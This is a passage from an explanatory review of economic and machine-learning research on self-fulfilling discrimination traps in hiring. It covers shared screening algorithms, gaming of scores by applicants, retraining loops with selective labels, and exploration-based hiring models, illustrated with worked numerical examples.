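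Discrimination arises only if the gain in reliability from extra buyers outweighs the crowding among them. That can happen when the number of sales responds strongly enough to the number of buyers, and when the number of buyers is neither very small nor very large. For the same reason, an improvement in ratings can create discrimination and a further improvement can remove it. Within part of the range where discrimination can arise, equal treatment is unstable, so a small shift in buyers' attention is enough to end it. Che and colleagues contrast this with models like Coate and Loury's, where equal treatment can be stable even if a discriminatory outcome also exists.

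In a market like this, someone who looked for a low-investment trap by measuring people's true quality would find no difference between the groups despite the discrimination, because the self-fulfilling belief is about how far a good rating can be trusted.

*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) roughly estimates the size of a related problem by fitting a model to data from an online platform for drivers, whose choices include how much effort to make. In the fitted model, a new minority driver's prospects on the platform are worth about €33 less than those of a new non-minority driver. Correcting the market's initial belief about minority drivers cuts the gap to about €17, and making the bias persistent raises it to about €49. More precise ratings narrow the gap but don't close it.

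## Theory: what shared errors do to the reward for effort

A worker rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. The value of the second application depends on whether the second employer would make the same mistake as the first. This made no difference in the worked example, where each worker met only one employer. When workers apply to several employers, shared errors can change the return to investment, regardless of any single vendor's market share.

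### Five applications, one offer

Suppose each person applies to five employers at once and needs only one offer. All five employers use the same rule, strict or lenient, and the test has the same error rates as before. In one case, each employer runs its own test with independent errors, so a qualified person who gets an unclear result from one employer is no more likely to get one from the next. In the other, all five use one shared test, and each person gets the same result everywhere. In both cases, places are unlimited, and employers judge an unclear result by the share of qualified people in the whole population, ignoring any earlier rejections.

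Under the strict rule with independent tests, a qualified person misses out only if all five results are unclear, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Under the lenient rule, an unqualified person gets an offer unless all five results are fails, and the probability of five fails is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a shared test, all five applications get the same result, so applying five times gives no better chance of an offer than applying once.

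| | Strict, independent tests | Strict, shared test | Lenient, independent tests | Lenient, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer if qualified | 92% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of an offer if unqualified | 0% | 0% | 67% | 20% |
| Return to investment | 92 | 40 | 33 | 80 |

Sharing the test therefore cuts the return on training under the strict rule and raises it under the lenient one. Independent tests give everyone extra chances, but under the strict rule only qualified people can benefit from them. Under the lenient rule, qualified people don't need the extra chances, and unqualified people can make up for their lack of training by applying widely.

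Sharing a test also affects which outcomes can last. With a shared test, both outcomes sustain themselves, as before, because the shares of people who qualify fall on either side of 62.5%, the level at which employers break even on unclear results. Neither outcome lasts with independent tests. If all employers are strict, 92% of people qualify, and rejecting unclear results costs employers money. If all are lenient, only 33% qualify, and accepting unclear results costs them money. At the only balance point, 62.5% of people qualify and employers accept about 44% of unclear results. This point tends to correct itself, unlike the unstable one in the original example, because employers become stricter when fewer people qualify, and with independent tests strictness raises the return on effort.

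In this example, the trap and the good outcome, in which 80% qualify, both exist only if employers share their errors. A shared test is worse than independent ones for a population that settles at 40% and better for one that settles at 80%.

Employers who pay attention to earlier rejections partly undo the benefit of independent tests. Suppose people apply to strict employers one after another and stop at the first offer. At the start, 92% of applicants are qualified, but among those rejected by four employers, 61% are, which is just low enough to justify the fifth employer being strict. An employer who treats a long job search as a bad sign is relying on other employers' errors, even if they share no software.

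Employers can, however, share a test without sharing a cutoff. Suppose everyone is in the trap with a shared test, and 10% of employers turn lenient. A person who applies to five employers at random has a 41% chance of reaching at least one lenient employer, so the return rises from 40 to 56. With a single application, it would rise only to 44. Once about 15% of employers are lenient, enough people are qualified that leniency is profitable on current data. If each person applied only once, this would take 56% of employers. The first employers to turn lenient would still lose money, but far fewer would have to do so than with single applications.

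### Shared rankings of fixed candidates

The best-known result on algorithmic monoculture concerns a different harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or a more accurate algorithmic ranking, which is the same for every firm that uses it.

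They prove that both firms may choose the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms had used their own evaluators. This happens because of the firm that hires second. If it uses the same list as the first firm, it gets the second name on that list, whereas a list of its own would give it a second opinion and might turn up someone the first list underrated. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own evaluators, losing that second opinion outweighs the gain in accuracy.

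The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must be better on average than the second. A firm must also do better when the competitor choosing before it has a less accurate list. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, and others do not. In one that does not, sharing a list makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the second firm to choose does better with the shared list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

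The losses in Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In one case with three candidates, total quality falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, the expected value of each firm's hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But if some candidates have negative value, the loss can turn a positive total into a negative one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) bounds the loss when no candidate has negative value. If firms choose their own sources of advice, and each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get in equilibrium.

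Neither paper models effort, since candidates' quality is fixed before firms choose their rankings. The factor of two therefore covers only losses from hiring the wrong people out of a given pool. If the screening system makes the pool worse, the loss can be larger. In the worked example, employers earn nearly four times as much outside the trap as in it.

### When places are limited

The five-application example lets the number of jobs vary. Under the strict rule, employers hire 85 of every 100 people if their tests are independent and 16 if they share a test. But many institutions have a roughly fixed number of places, and *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) works out the effect of sharing in that case.

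In their model, each applicant has a true value, and employers see that value plus a random error. If employers share an algorithm, they all make the same error about an applicant. Otherwise, their errors are independent. There are fewer places than applicants, and employers fill every place. The outcome is a stable matching, which means no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. Every employer ends up with the same cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

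With independent errors, an applicant gets a place if the highest of their scores clears the cutoff. With a shared error there is only one score. The same number of people get places either way, so the cutoff must be lower when employers share. Peng and Garg prove three main results:

- With independent errors and many employers, almost everyone who gets a place is among the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. With a shared error, mistakes remain however many employers there are.
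- With a shared error, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because an offer from one employer means an offer from all.
- Sending more applications raises the chance of a place when errors are independent, but makes no difference when employers share them.

Applicants in this model can change how many applications they send but not how good they are, though the model still has implications for investment. In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, true values run evenly from 0 to 1, errors run evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and half the applicants get places. With a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a place equals their true value. Someone who improves from 0.3 to 0.4 gains ten percentage points, as does someone who improves from 0.45 to 0.55. With a very large number of independent employers, the first person gains almost nothing, while the second goes from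 almost no chance to near certainty. Shared errors therefore spread the reward for effort over everyone, whereas independent errors concentrate it on people near the cutoff. A shared score may also make acceptance more valuable, since successful applicants get their first choice.

The first result can reverse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites later work by Peng and Garg, which shows that hiring with many independent evaluations approaches a lottery if very large errors are common enough. If hiring were a lottery, nobody would have a reason to invest.

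Fixing the number of places also changes the worked example. Suppose there are 40 places per 100 applicants, and employers always fill them, taking passes first and then unclear results. The return and the percentage of people who qualify both settle at 63 with five independent tests and at 56 with a shared test, a much smaller gap than the 92 against 40 in the table. The trap also disappears, because employers fill all 40 places however little they think of the applicants as a whole.

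Even then, a shared algorithm can leave jobs empty if employers all pursue the same people. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, model firms that see identical scores and can interview only a limited number of applicants. If ten firms have one interview each and all invite the top scorer, at most one makes a hire. Firms do much better if they allow for competition, for example by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skipping the second. With N firms, as interview slots become very scarce, the number of hires under this kind of strategy approaches N times the number when every firm simply invites the top scorers. It also comes close to the most a central planner could achieve.

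To do this, a firm has to know how many others are interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues find that a firm would need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own hiring history, so they want platforms to tell firms how crowded each part of the pool is. Applicants' scores are fixed in the model, so it has no direct implications for effort. But when firms are naive, a person who trains hard enough to become the second-best candidate may get no interview, which would weaken the incentive to train.

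### The dispute over exclusion

The philosophical objection to shared algorithms starts from mistakes about individuals. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that one employer's arbitrary decision does not by itself wrong the person rejected. An employer who hires only people who enjoy puns chooses badly, but applicants have no general right to an employer who chooses well. Creel and Hellman argue that applicants are wronged when many employers apply the same arbitrary criterion, because it can then shut a person out of much of a sector.

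Machine learning can easily produce such criteria. Creel and Hellman imagine training data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be bad employees. A model could learn to reject Williams graduates, and every employer that used it would repeat the mistake. The model could pass standard fairness tests and still misjudge the same people. Creel and Hellman would like governments to stop any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending in a sector, but warn that rival systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

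Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested that warning in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the share of people whom every model gets wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were unrelated. (Under the strict rule, the shared test gets 60% of qualified people wrong if unclear results count as errors, against an expected 8%, a ratio of nearly 8.) They then trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as employment and health insurance in US census data. Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though their overall error rates were nearly identical. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals.

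Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. These experiments measure errors on fixed datasets and do not model effort. Researchers have since looked for systemic rejection in the records of hiring systems in use.

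Hedden and Raghavan reply that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, someone rejected by one employer may be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. Independent algorithms seem to exclude fewer people only if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, and that is because there are more jobs in that case. Bommasani and colleagues themselves accept that some people must be rejected everywhere when candidates outnumber openings.

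This objection applies to the five-application example, where much of the difference between shared and independent tests under the strict rule comes from the number of jobs. It does not rule out self-fulfilling beliefs, though, because groups can have very different outcomes even when the total number of jobs is the same. Suppose two groups of 50 people compete for 40 places, and employers share the test. Employers first hire people from either group who pass, then people from group A with unclear results, and only then people from group B with unclear results.

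| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Return to investment | 70 | 40 |
| Share who qualify | 70% | 40% |
| People who get places | 32 | 8 |
| People left out | 18 | 42 |
| Share of unclear results from qualified people | 87.5% | 67% |

Employers are right to prefer group A's unclear results, but only because their preference gave group A more reason to train. Sixty people are left without places, the same number as if employers had treated the groups alike. This outcome could not last if the tests were independent and each person made five applications. Enough qualified people would pass at least one test to fill all 40 places, and a pass proves the same thing in either group. About 63% of each group would then qualify. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on a pass being conclusive, but the example shows that one group can be trapped even when the number of places is fixed.

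Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias is more likely to exclude a whole group than many separate algorithms are. If no algorithm has such a bias, only separate algorithms can exclude a whole group. When nothing is known about the algorithms, Hedden and Raghavan treat every ranking as equally likely, so each group faces the same risk whether the algorithms are shared or separate. This last argument cannot apply when people choose whether to invest, because if every ranking is equally likely regardless of qualifications, nobody gains anything by becoming qualified.

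They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance. This is a good reply to the worry that people are stuck with a permanent label, but a system can respond to improvement and still reward it too little. In the two-group example, the test does respond to qualifications, and most of group B still finds that the reward isn't worth the effort.

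Some critics also object that a shared algorithm is unfair because it gives certain people no chance, whereas separate ones give most people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that candidates do not have equal claims to a job, because some are better qualified. That reply is incomplete when people choose whether to become qualified, because Group B's weaker claims are then partly a result of the rule that the argument is meant to defend.

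In the worked example, people learn their test results only after training, but a student at Williams might hear about the shared error while still deciding how hard to work. Suppose everyone could foresee what the shared test would show if they became qualified. Under the strict rule, the 40% who would pass face a return of 100, so they all train. The other 60% face a return of zero, so none of them do. The share who qualify is still 40%, but now no one with an unclear result is qualified, so the employer's strictness looks entirely justified.

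One of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments becomes stronger when people choose their investment. They note that a shared system could combine many algorithms into one, called an ensemble. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the employers' scores picked the best people, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm third. In the worked example, pooling five independent tests would prove 92% of qualified people qualified, and only about 3 in 10,000 unqualified people would escape a fail. Even under the strict rule, the return would be 92, and rejecting unclear results would make sense only if an employer believed that fewer than about 2% of people were qualified, so the trap would disappear.

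The improvement comes from having five tests' worth of information about each person. A vendor that sells one test to five employers provides only one test's worth. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building a true ensemble might mean repeating the work of every separate evaluator, and they are unsure whether it is practical. (Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to randomise some of their selections.)

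### When a score rewards improvement

The discussion so far has assumed that people can improve their chances only by becoming qualified. They may also be able to game the test, and a shared test gives everyone the same target. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), an earlier paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, studies when a scoring rule encourages real improvement. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the measurements that those activities affect, and chooses how to turn them into a score.

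Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. In a simple version, an hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 3, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either mark.

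The general condition depends on how much time it takes to replace one kind of effort with others. To earn the same marks as an hour of study, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Studying takes less time, so a suitable grading scheme can get the student to spend all their time on it. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would be enough, and the student would not study at all under any scheme in which higher marks never lower the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general, and that if any such scheme can produce the desired mix of effort, a weighted sum of the measurements can too.

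This model has one evaluator. Hedden and Raghavan extend its logic to many employers and conclude that sharing a screening system could either reduce or increase gaming. A single crude test used by every employer rewards gaming, as a grade based on the test alone does. With separate tests, real improvement raises an applicant's score on all of them, but gaming one can still be the better strategy because an applicant needs only one offer. If the test and the homework were two employers' separate screens, and only the applicant's best score mattered, cheating on one would still beat studying by 3 points to 2. A shared system that averaged both measurements would favour studying. Protection against gaming therefore depends on how many different measurements count toward one decision, and employers can have few of those with or without a common vendor.

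Separate tests also give an advantage to people with the time and money to prepare for more than one. Hedden and Raghavan imagine a system with two admissions exams, in which half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half accept only the ACT. Students who could prepare for both would compete in two separate pools. If every college accepted either exam, students who could prepare for only one would be able to apply anywhere, and those who could prepare for both would gain less from doing so.

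All of this assumes that people know how the score works. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the student knows exactly how each activity affects the grade and always wants a higher one. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to real screening, with applicants who want only to pass with a reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect what it measures. An evaluator who sets the right weights but keeps them secret may therefore not get the effort those weights were meant to encourage. Kleinberg and Raghavan also argue that secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming, because people learn about a rule from its decisions, and insiders learn sooner than everyone else.

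## Theory and simulation: whether a learning system finds its way out

A gatekeeper can revise its initial belief by comparing its predictions with what happened, retraining its model and changing its rule. Whether a few rounds of this correct a wrong belief depends mainly on how people respond between rounds and on whose outcomes the gatekeeper sees.

### The retraining loop

Retraining repeats four steps:

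1. The gatekeeper deploys a rule.
2. People find out about the rule and decide whether to invest.
3. The gatekeeper applies the rule and records how the people it accepted turn out.
4. It refits its model to those records, and the refitted model sets the next rule.

In the worked example, one gatekeeper screens for every job. Suppose for now that it also learns which of the people it rejected were qualified. In the trap, two thirds of the people with unclear results are qualified, but accepting them is worthwhile only if at least five sixths are, so refitting produces the strict rule again. A larger sample would make the two-thirds estimate more precise but wouldn't change the decision.

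The loop can also undo an attempt to leave the trap. Suppose the gatekeeper turns lenient. The first cohort decided whether to train while the strict rule was in force, so only 24 of the 36 people hired with unclear results are qualified (67%). A gatekeeper that refits straight away becomes strict again. Had it stayed lenient, 48 of the 52 people hired with unclear results in the next cohort would have been qualified (92%). But waiting for that cohort isn't enough if the gatekeeper trains on both cohorts together, because the combined share is 72 of 88 (82%), just under the 83% it needs to stay lenient. The combined share passes 83% only after a third cohort. Frequent retraining and long data histories, which usually improve a model, can therefore both return the gatekeeper to the strict rule.

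In the good outcome, retraining the gatekeeper frequently can help. Suppose it wrongly turns strict when 80% of applicants qualify. The first cohort has already trained, so full records would show 48 qualified people rejected for every 4 unqualified ones. If the gatekeeper is refitted on those records before the next cohort decides whether to train, it returns to the lenient rule and no trap forms. This safeguard requires data on whether the rejected applicants were qualified, which the gatekeeper usually lacks.

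### What selective labels hide

An employer learns how well someone does the job only by hiring them. The resulting gap in the data is called selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to 2017 work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. A judge learns whether a defendant will commit another crime before trial only by releasing them. The paper also cites research on lending algorithms, which found that tests on approved borrowers systematically misstate accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

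In the trap, 16 of every 100 applicants pass, 36 get unclear results and 48 fail. The strict gatekeeper hires only the 16 who pass, all of whom turn out to be qualified, so it has no outcomes for the other 84. Even if it can treat everyone who fails as unqualified, any number of the 36 with unclear results could be qualified, so the qualified share could be anywhere from 16% to 52%.

Gatekeepers can fill this gap in several ways, with very different results. One is to train only on the people they accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example where everyone the model accepts succeeds, so refitting pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed. In the worked example, a model trained on 16 successes and no failures could predict success for everyone. That might end the trap by accident, but the gatekeeper would lose money on the first lenient cohort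 and might well return to stricter screening.

Another way is to count everyone who was turned away as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes this as a common approach in hiring software. The gatekeeper in the trap would then estimate that 16% of people are qualified when 40% are. If 80% were qualified, the same method would give 32%, so a strict gatekeeper would find support for its rule in either case.

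A third way is to let a model guess the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this for measuring gaps between groups, and *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) studies retraining on labels that the model itself assigned. Such guesses are easy to make, but if no one with an unclear result has ever been hired, they have to rest on assumptions about those people. A better option is to find out from another source how often qualified people pass. If the gatekeeper knew that 40% of qualified people pass, it could infer from the 16% pass rate that 40% of applicants were qualified.

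Selective labels also make it hard to tell why a strict rule lasts. A system that has kept the same strict rule through years of retraining may be in a low-investment trap, or it may simply be wrong. If 70% of applicants still qualified under the rule, an employer with full records would notice that it was giving up 12 per 100 applicants by rejecting unclear results, but an employer that never accepts applicants with unclear results couldn't notice this because it has no record of how they would have turned out.

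### When a nearly perfect classifier exists

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to study the retraining loop when the gatekeeper sees everyone's outcome. Applicants have many features instead of a single score, and the same feature can mean different things in different groups, for instance because referees describe competent men and women differently. As before, people invest if their cost is below the return, which is the value of acceptance, w, times the gap between the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified people in their group. The institution then picks the rule that earns it the most, given how many people in each group are now qualified, and the cycle repeats.

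The results depend heavily on whether a perfect classifier exists, meaning a rule that accepts every qualified person and rejects everyone else. If one such rule works for all groups, only one equilibrium has any investment, and in it every group invests as much as the reward justifies. In the worked example, a perfect test would raise the return to 100 and everyone would qualify.

A nearly perfect classifier is almost as good as a perfect one, unless very few people are qualified at the start. For a single group, with equal stakes for good and bad hires, Liu and colleagues suppose that some rule misjudges at most a share ε of qualified people and at most a share ε of unqualified people. If the qualified share starts between s and 1 − s, and the cost distribution meets some technical conditions, the loop ends with a qualified share of at least G(w(1 − ε/s)), where G(c) is again the share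 of people whose cost is at most c. With errors of 2% and a starting share of at least 20%, people end up investing at least as much as they would for 90% of the full reward. If the starting share could be as low as 5%, the guarantee drops to 60%.

Liu and colleagues point out that an institution can check its data to see whether such a rule exists. This works in their model because, as they acknowledge, they assume away selective labels. A real employer could measure how many of its hires are unqualified, but not how many qualified people it turned away.

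A single rule can produce lasting inequality between groups that face identical costs if the same features mean different things in each group. In one of the paper's examples, a line perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people within each group, but it runs in a different direction for each, and the institution has to use one rule for everyone. If the institution gains more from a good hire than it loses from a bad one, it fits its rule to the group with more qualified people. That group then has more reason to invest and stays ahead. There are two stable outcomes, one favouring each group, and an equal outcome that any small disturbance upsets. If the groups' lines differ by 45 degrees, the favoured group gets the full return on investing and the other gets half.

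If a bad hire loses more than a good one gains, the same example has no stable equilibrium. The institution then mainly tries to avoid unqualified people, so it fits the rule to the group that has more of them. That group starts to invest, the other falls behind, and the institution refits the rule to the group that is now behind. Retraining repeats this cycle endlessly, so an auditor who looked at a single year would draw the wrong conclusion about which group the system favours.

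Coate and Loury's problem returns when no rule can separate qualified from unqualified people even within one group. Liu and colleagues prove that several equilibria can then exist however many features the institution uses, and that a suitable distribution of costs can produce any number of stable equilibria.

For their simulations, Liu and colleagues used 2003 statistics on 301,536 American credit scores, published by the Federal Reserve and broken down by race. They assumed that people acquire the ability to repay at a cost. The scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlap heavily, so the data are far from the perfect case. With costs spread evenly, giving each racial group its own rule changed the final qualified share by less than three percentage points, with small gains for White and Asian borrowers and small losses for Black and Hispanic borrowers. They then chose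 cost distributions with two peaks, so that a group could have more than one stable outcome, and the starting point mattered a great deal. From some starting shares, separate rules left one group investing far less than under a joint rule. In another run, with much lower investment costs for Black borrowers, the system began to cycle.

Only the score distributions in these simulations come from real data. Liu and colleagues assumed the costs and the way people respond, and they warn against reading the results as policy advice. The simulations show that credit scores are noisy enough for a trap to be possible if costs have the right shape, but nobody knows whether real costs have that shape.

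### Too little data about a group

A learning system can also get stuck without anyone changing how much they invest. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire one worker and can see the records of everyone hired before. The groups are equally skilled, but firms don't know that, so they estimate a separate model for each group. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms underestimate the whole group and stop hiring from it, so they collect no data that could correct the estimate.

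This doesn't always happen. If each firm chooses between one candidate from each group, the majority candidate will sometimes be so weak that even an underrated minority candidate looks better. The firm then hires the minority candidate, later firms learn from the result, and the error fades. With many majority candidates for each minority candidate, at least one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda prove that, with a single observable trait, the risk of permanent exclusion stays substantial once the number of majority candidates per firm exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms, which is about ten for a thousand firms. In their simulations of a thousand firms, each run 4,000 times, permanent exclusion was rare when the groups were equal in number and became more common as the majority grew.

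Onuchic groups this model with Che and colleagues' model of online ratings as a "learning trap". In Komiyama and Noda's version, the belief is false, and hiring a few dozen more minority workers would probably reveal that. In a low-investment trap the belief is true, so the extra hiring would confirm it. Komiyama and Noda remark that if workers could choose their skills, being underestimated would discourage minority workers from improving them, which would worsen the inequality. They don't model this, but it is a plausible way for a false belief to become true.

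In the main model of Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, the firm correctly believes that every group has the same average skill, but it has trouble telling individuals apart. Its judgement of a group's applicants gets noisier when it has hired few of them recently, because old data go out of date. As in Phelps's model, noisy evidence keeps the firm's estimates close to the group average, which here is below the hiring bar. So the firm hires fewer people from the group, its evidence gets noisier still, and hiring from the group can fall to zero.

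The step from one period to the next is

next period's noise variance = 1 / (P × q)^b,

where P is the size of the group, q is the share of its applicants hired and b sets how quickly data reduce noise. Take one of their examples, with P = 12, b = 1 and a hiring bar one standard deviation above average skill. A perfectly informed firm would hire 16% of applicants. If the noise variance starts just below 2, hiring settles at about 7%. If it starts just above 2, hiring falls to zero. A small difference in the quality of the original data therefore decides whether a group is hired at all, and smaller groups need better data to begin with.

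The same split appeared when Baek and Makhdoumi simulated a more realistic system. It scored 5,000 applicants per period on ten features and refitted a standard regression to the latest hires. The target hiring rate was 30%, but after 100 periods every run had either no hiring or a rate between 20% and 25%. The cause was regularisation, a common technique that shrinks a model's estimates toward zero when data are scarce. It protects against overreacting to a small sample, but here it meant that a firm with little data found nobody good enough to hire.

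In an extension, applicants can raise their skill through effort that the firm sees, for example on a CV. The same two outcomes remain if effort is burdensome enough. Members of the group that the firm hires make some effort, while effort in the excluded group falls toward zero. Groups that started with equal ability end up with different skill levels because the firm had less initial data about one of them. Of these learning models, this one comes closest to the full chain in which people are rejected, respond by making less effort, and become less qualified.

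A gap can last without any mistaken or self-fulfilling belief. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models colleges that measure merit perfectly and treat two identical groups alike. In the model, attending college makes people more likely to succeed. Gaps that arise by chance eventually fade, but they become permanent if the leading group gets even a slight extra advantage, such as better connections.

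### The case for self-correction

There are good reasons to expect real systems to do better than these models. One is that better prediction leaves fewer unclear results to interpret. In the worked example, if an improved test cuts unclear results by the same proportion for qualified and unqualified people, the trap disappears once the cut exceeds 37.5%. With a 40% cut, 64% of applicants qualify even under the strict rule, which is enough to make leniency more profitable than strictness. If a bad hire costs 10 instead of 5, the cut has to exceed about 62%.

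Some evidence from employers is encouraging. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites a 2008 study by David Autor and David Scarborough, who found that when a national retail chain introduced a standardised test, its hires stayed longer and the minority share did not fall. But better screening can remove a trap only if the improvement is large, and actual predictions can be weak. The standard model that Li and colleagues built from application data ranked applicants the firm hired above those it interviewed and rejected in only 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer systems may do better, but they can't extract information that an application doesn't contain.

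Employers also learn about workers after hiring them. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, reasoned that if firms judge young workers by easily seen traits such as education, those traits should matter less for pay, and harder-to-see traits more, as firms learn who is productive. They found this pattern in American survey data on young men, using a military aptitude test and the father's education as the harder-to-see traits. They found little evidence that employers used race in this way when setting wages.

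If pay eventually reflects skill, training has a reward that the initial screen doesn't control. In the worked example, the strict rule would stop being self-fulfilling if on-the-job learning made the job worth at least 56% more to a qualified worker. That threshold is high because a qualified person still has only a 40% chance of being hired. Wage data cover only people with jobs, so a finding that employers correct their views of workers they hired is weak evidence that they do the same for people they rejected.

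Close observation doesn't always correct a belief either. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025), everyone's results are visible, but society never revises its view of a person's innate ability. When someone it underrates does well, it attributes the result to unusually productive effort. An evaluator who values effort then assesses that person more closely, which leads them to work harder. The stereotype survives, but it has the opposite effect of a low-investment trap. The downward spiral instead affects people whom society overrates. Their disappointing results make effort look pointless, so the evaluator assesses them less, and they have less reason to try. Whether a wrong belief raises or lowers effort thus depends on whether the evaluator responds by looking more closely or by shutting people out.

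### Systems that explore

A gatekeeper can deliberately accept some people to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and the company hired only about 10% of those it interviewed.

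Li and colleagues trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to choose which later applicants to interview. The conventional model picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two people had the same prediction, it ranked the one with the less familiar background higher. Both models updated after every 100 applicants.

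| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of people selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

So exploration slightly reduced the gain in accuracy and reversed the effect on diversity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of applicants selected by the exploring model fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

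These are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who never got an interview would have done. To address this, Li and colleagues compared the models' scores with outcomes among people who did get interviews, reweighted those outcomes to represent everyone the models selected, and made use of the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. The models did better than the recruiters under all three methods. However, "quality" mostly means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If interviewers underrate a group, both models will learn to do the same.

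The study offers less evidence about learning over time. Neither model visibly learned during the 16-month test, perhaps because it was short and the models could update only on people the company had actually interviewed. Li and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which one group's quality rose steadily. When Black applicants improved, the exploring model detected the change much sooner, while the conventional model caught up slowly because it selected so few of them. Faster detection matters for escaping a low-investment trap, since people who start investing more will see little reward until the screening system detects their improvement. But the simulated applicants improved regardless of what the models did, so the simulations can't show whether exploration would encourage people to invest.

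In the worked example, exploration mostly wouldn't help. If the gatekeeper accepted only a few unclear cases, too few people would train in response, and the results would mislead the gatekeeper just as a small test of the lenient rule would. Exploration therefore works well against a learning trap but poorly against a low-investment trap, where leniency has to be widespread enough and last long enough for people to respond. An uncertainty bonus works against lasting leniency because it shrinks as data accumulate.

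Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using exploring models for hiring. They also warn that one firm's gains may not carry over to a whole market. A single firm that explores can find strong candidates whom others overlook, but if every firm explores, they will compete for the same people and may run short of them. Li and colleagues add that changes in what employers look for could affect which skills people acquire, but they don't try to predict how.

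### What pooled records can add

A vendor that serves many employers can combine their records, which helps when the problem is a small sample. Komiyama and Noda note that underestimation would be worse if firms shared less. In Baek and Makhdoumi's example, two identical employers that pooled their data would end up hiring about 12% of the group instead of 7%, and could recover from a starting noise variance of up to about 4.6 instead of 2. Data from other groups can also help if they carry over well enough to keep the noise below the critical level.

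Pooling can't supply outcomes that no employer has produced. If a thousand employers apply the strict rule to 100 applicants each, the vendor gets 16,000 records of successful hires and none of people with unclear results. If ten of those employers are lenient, it gets about 360 such records, enough to show that roughly two thirds of these people are qualified. So a little disagreement among employers can be more informative than a very large number of identical decisions. In a low-investment trap, though, those records would only confirm the strict rule.

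Shared screening may remove the disagreement between screeners that makes such checks possible. Li and colleagues could test for hidden differences between interviewed and rejected applicants partly because human recruiters varied so much in leniency. A recruiter at the 75th percentile granted interviews at a 50% higher rate than one at the 25th. If one model with one cutoff had made all those decisions, they could not have made that comparison.

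## Laboratory experiments: do people invest less when the evaluator expects less?

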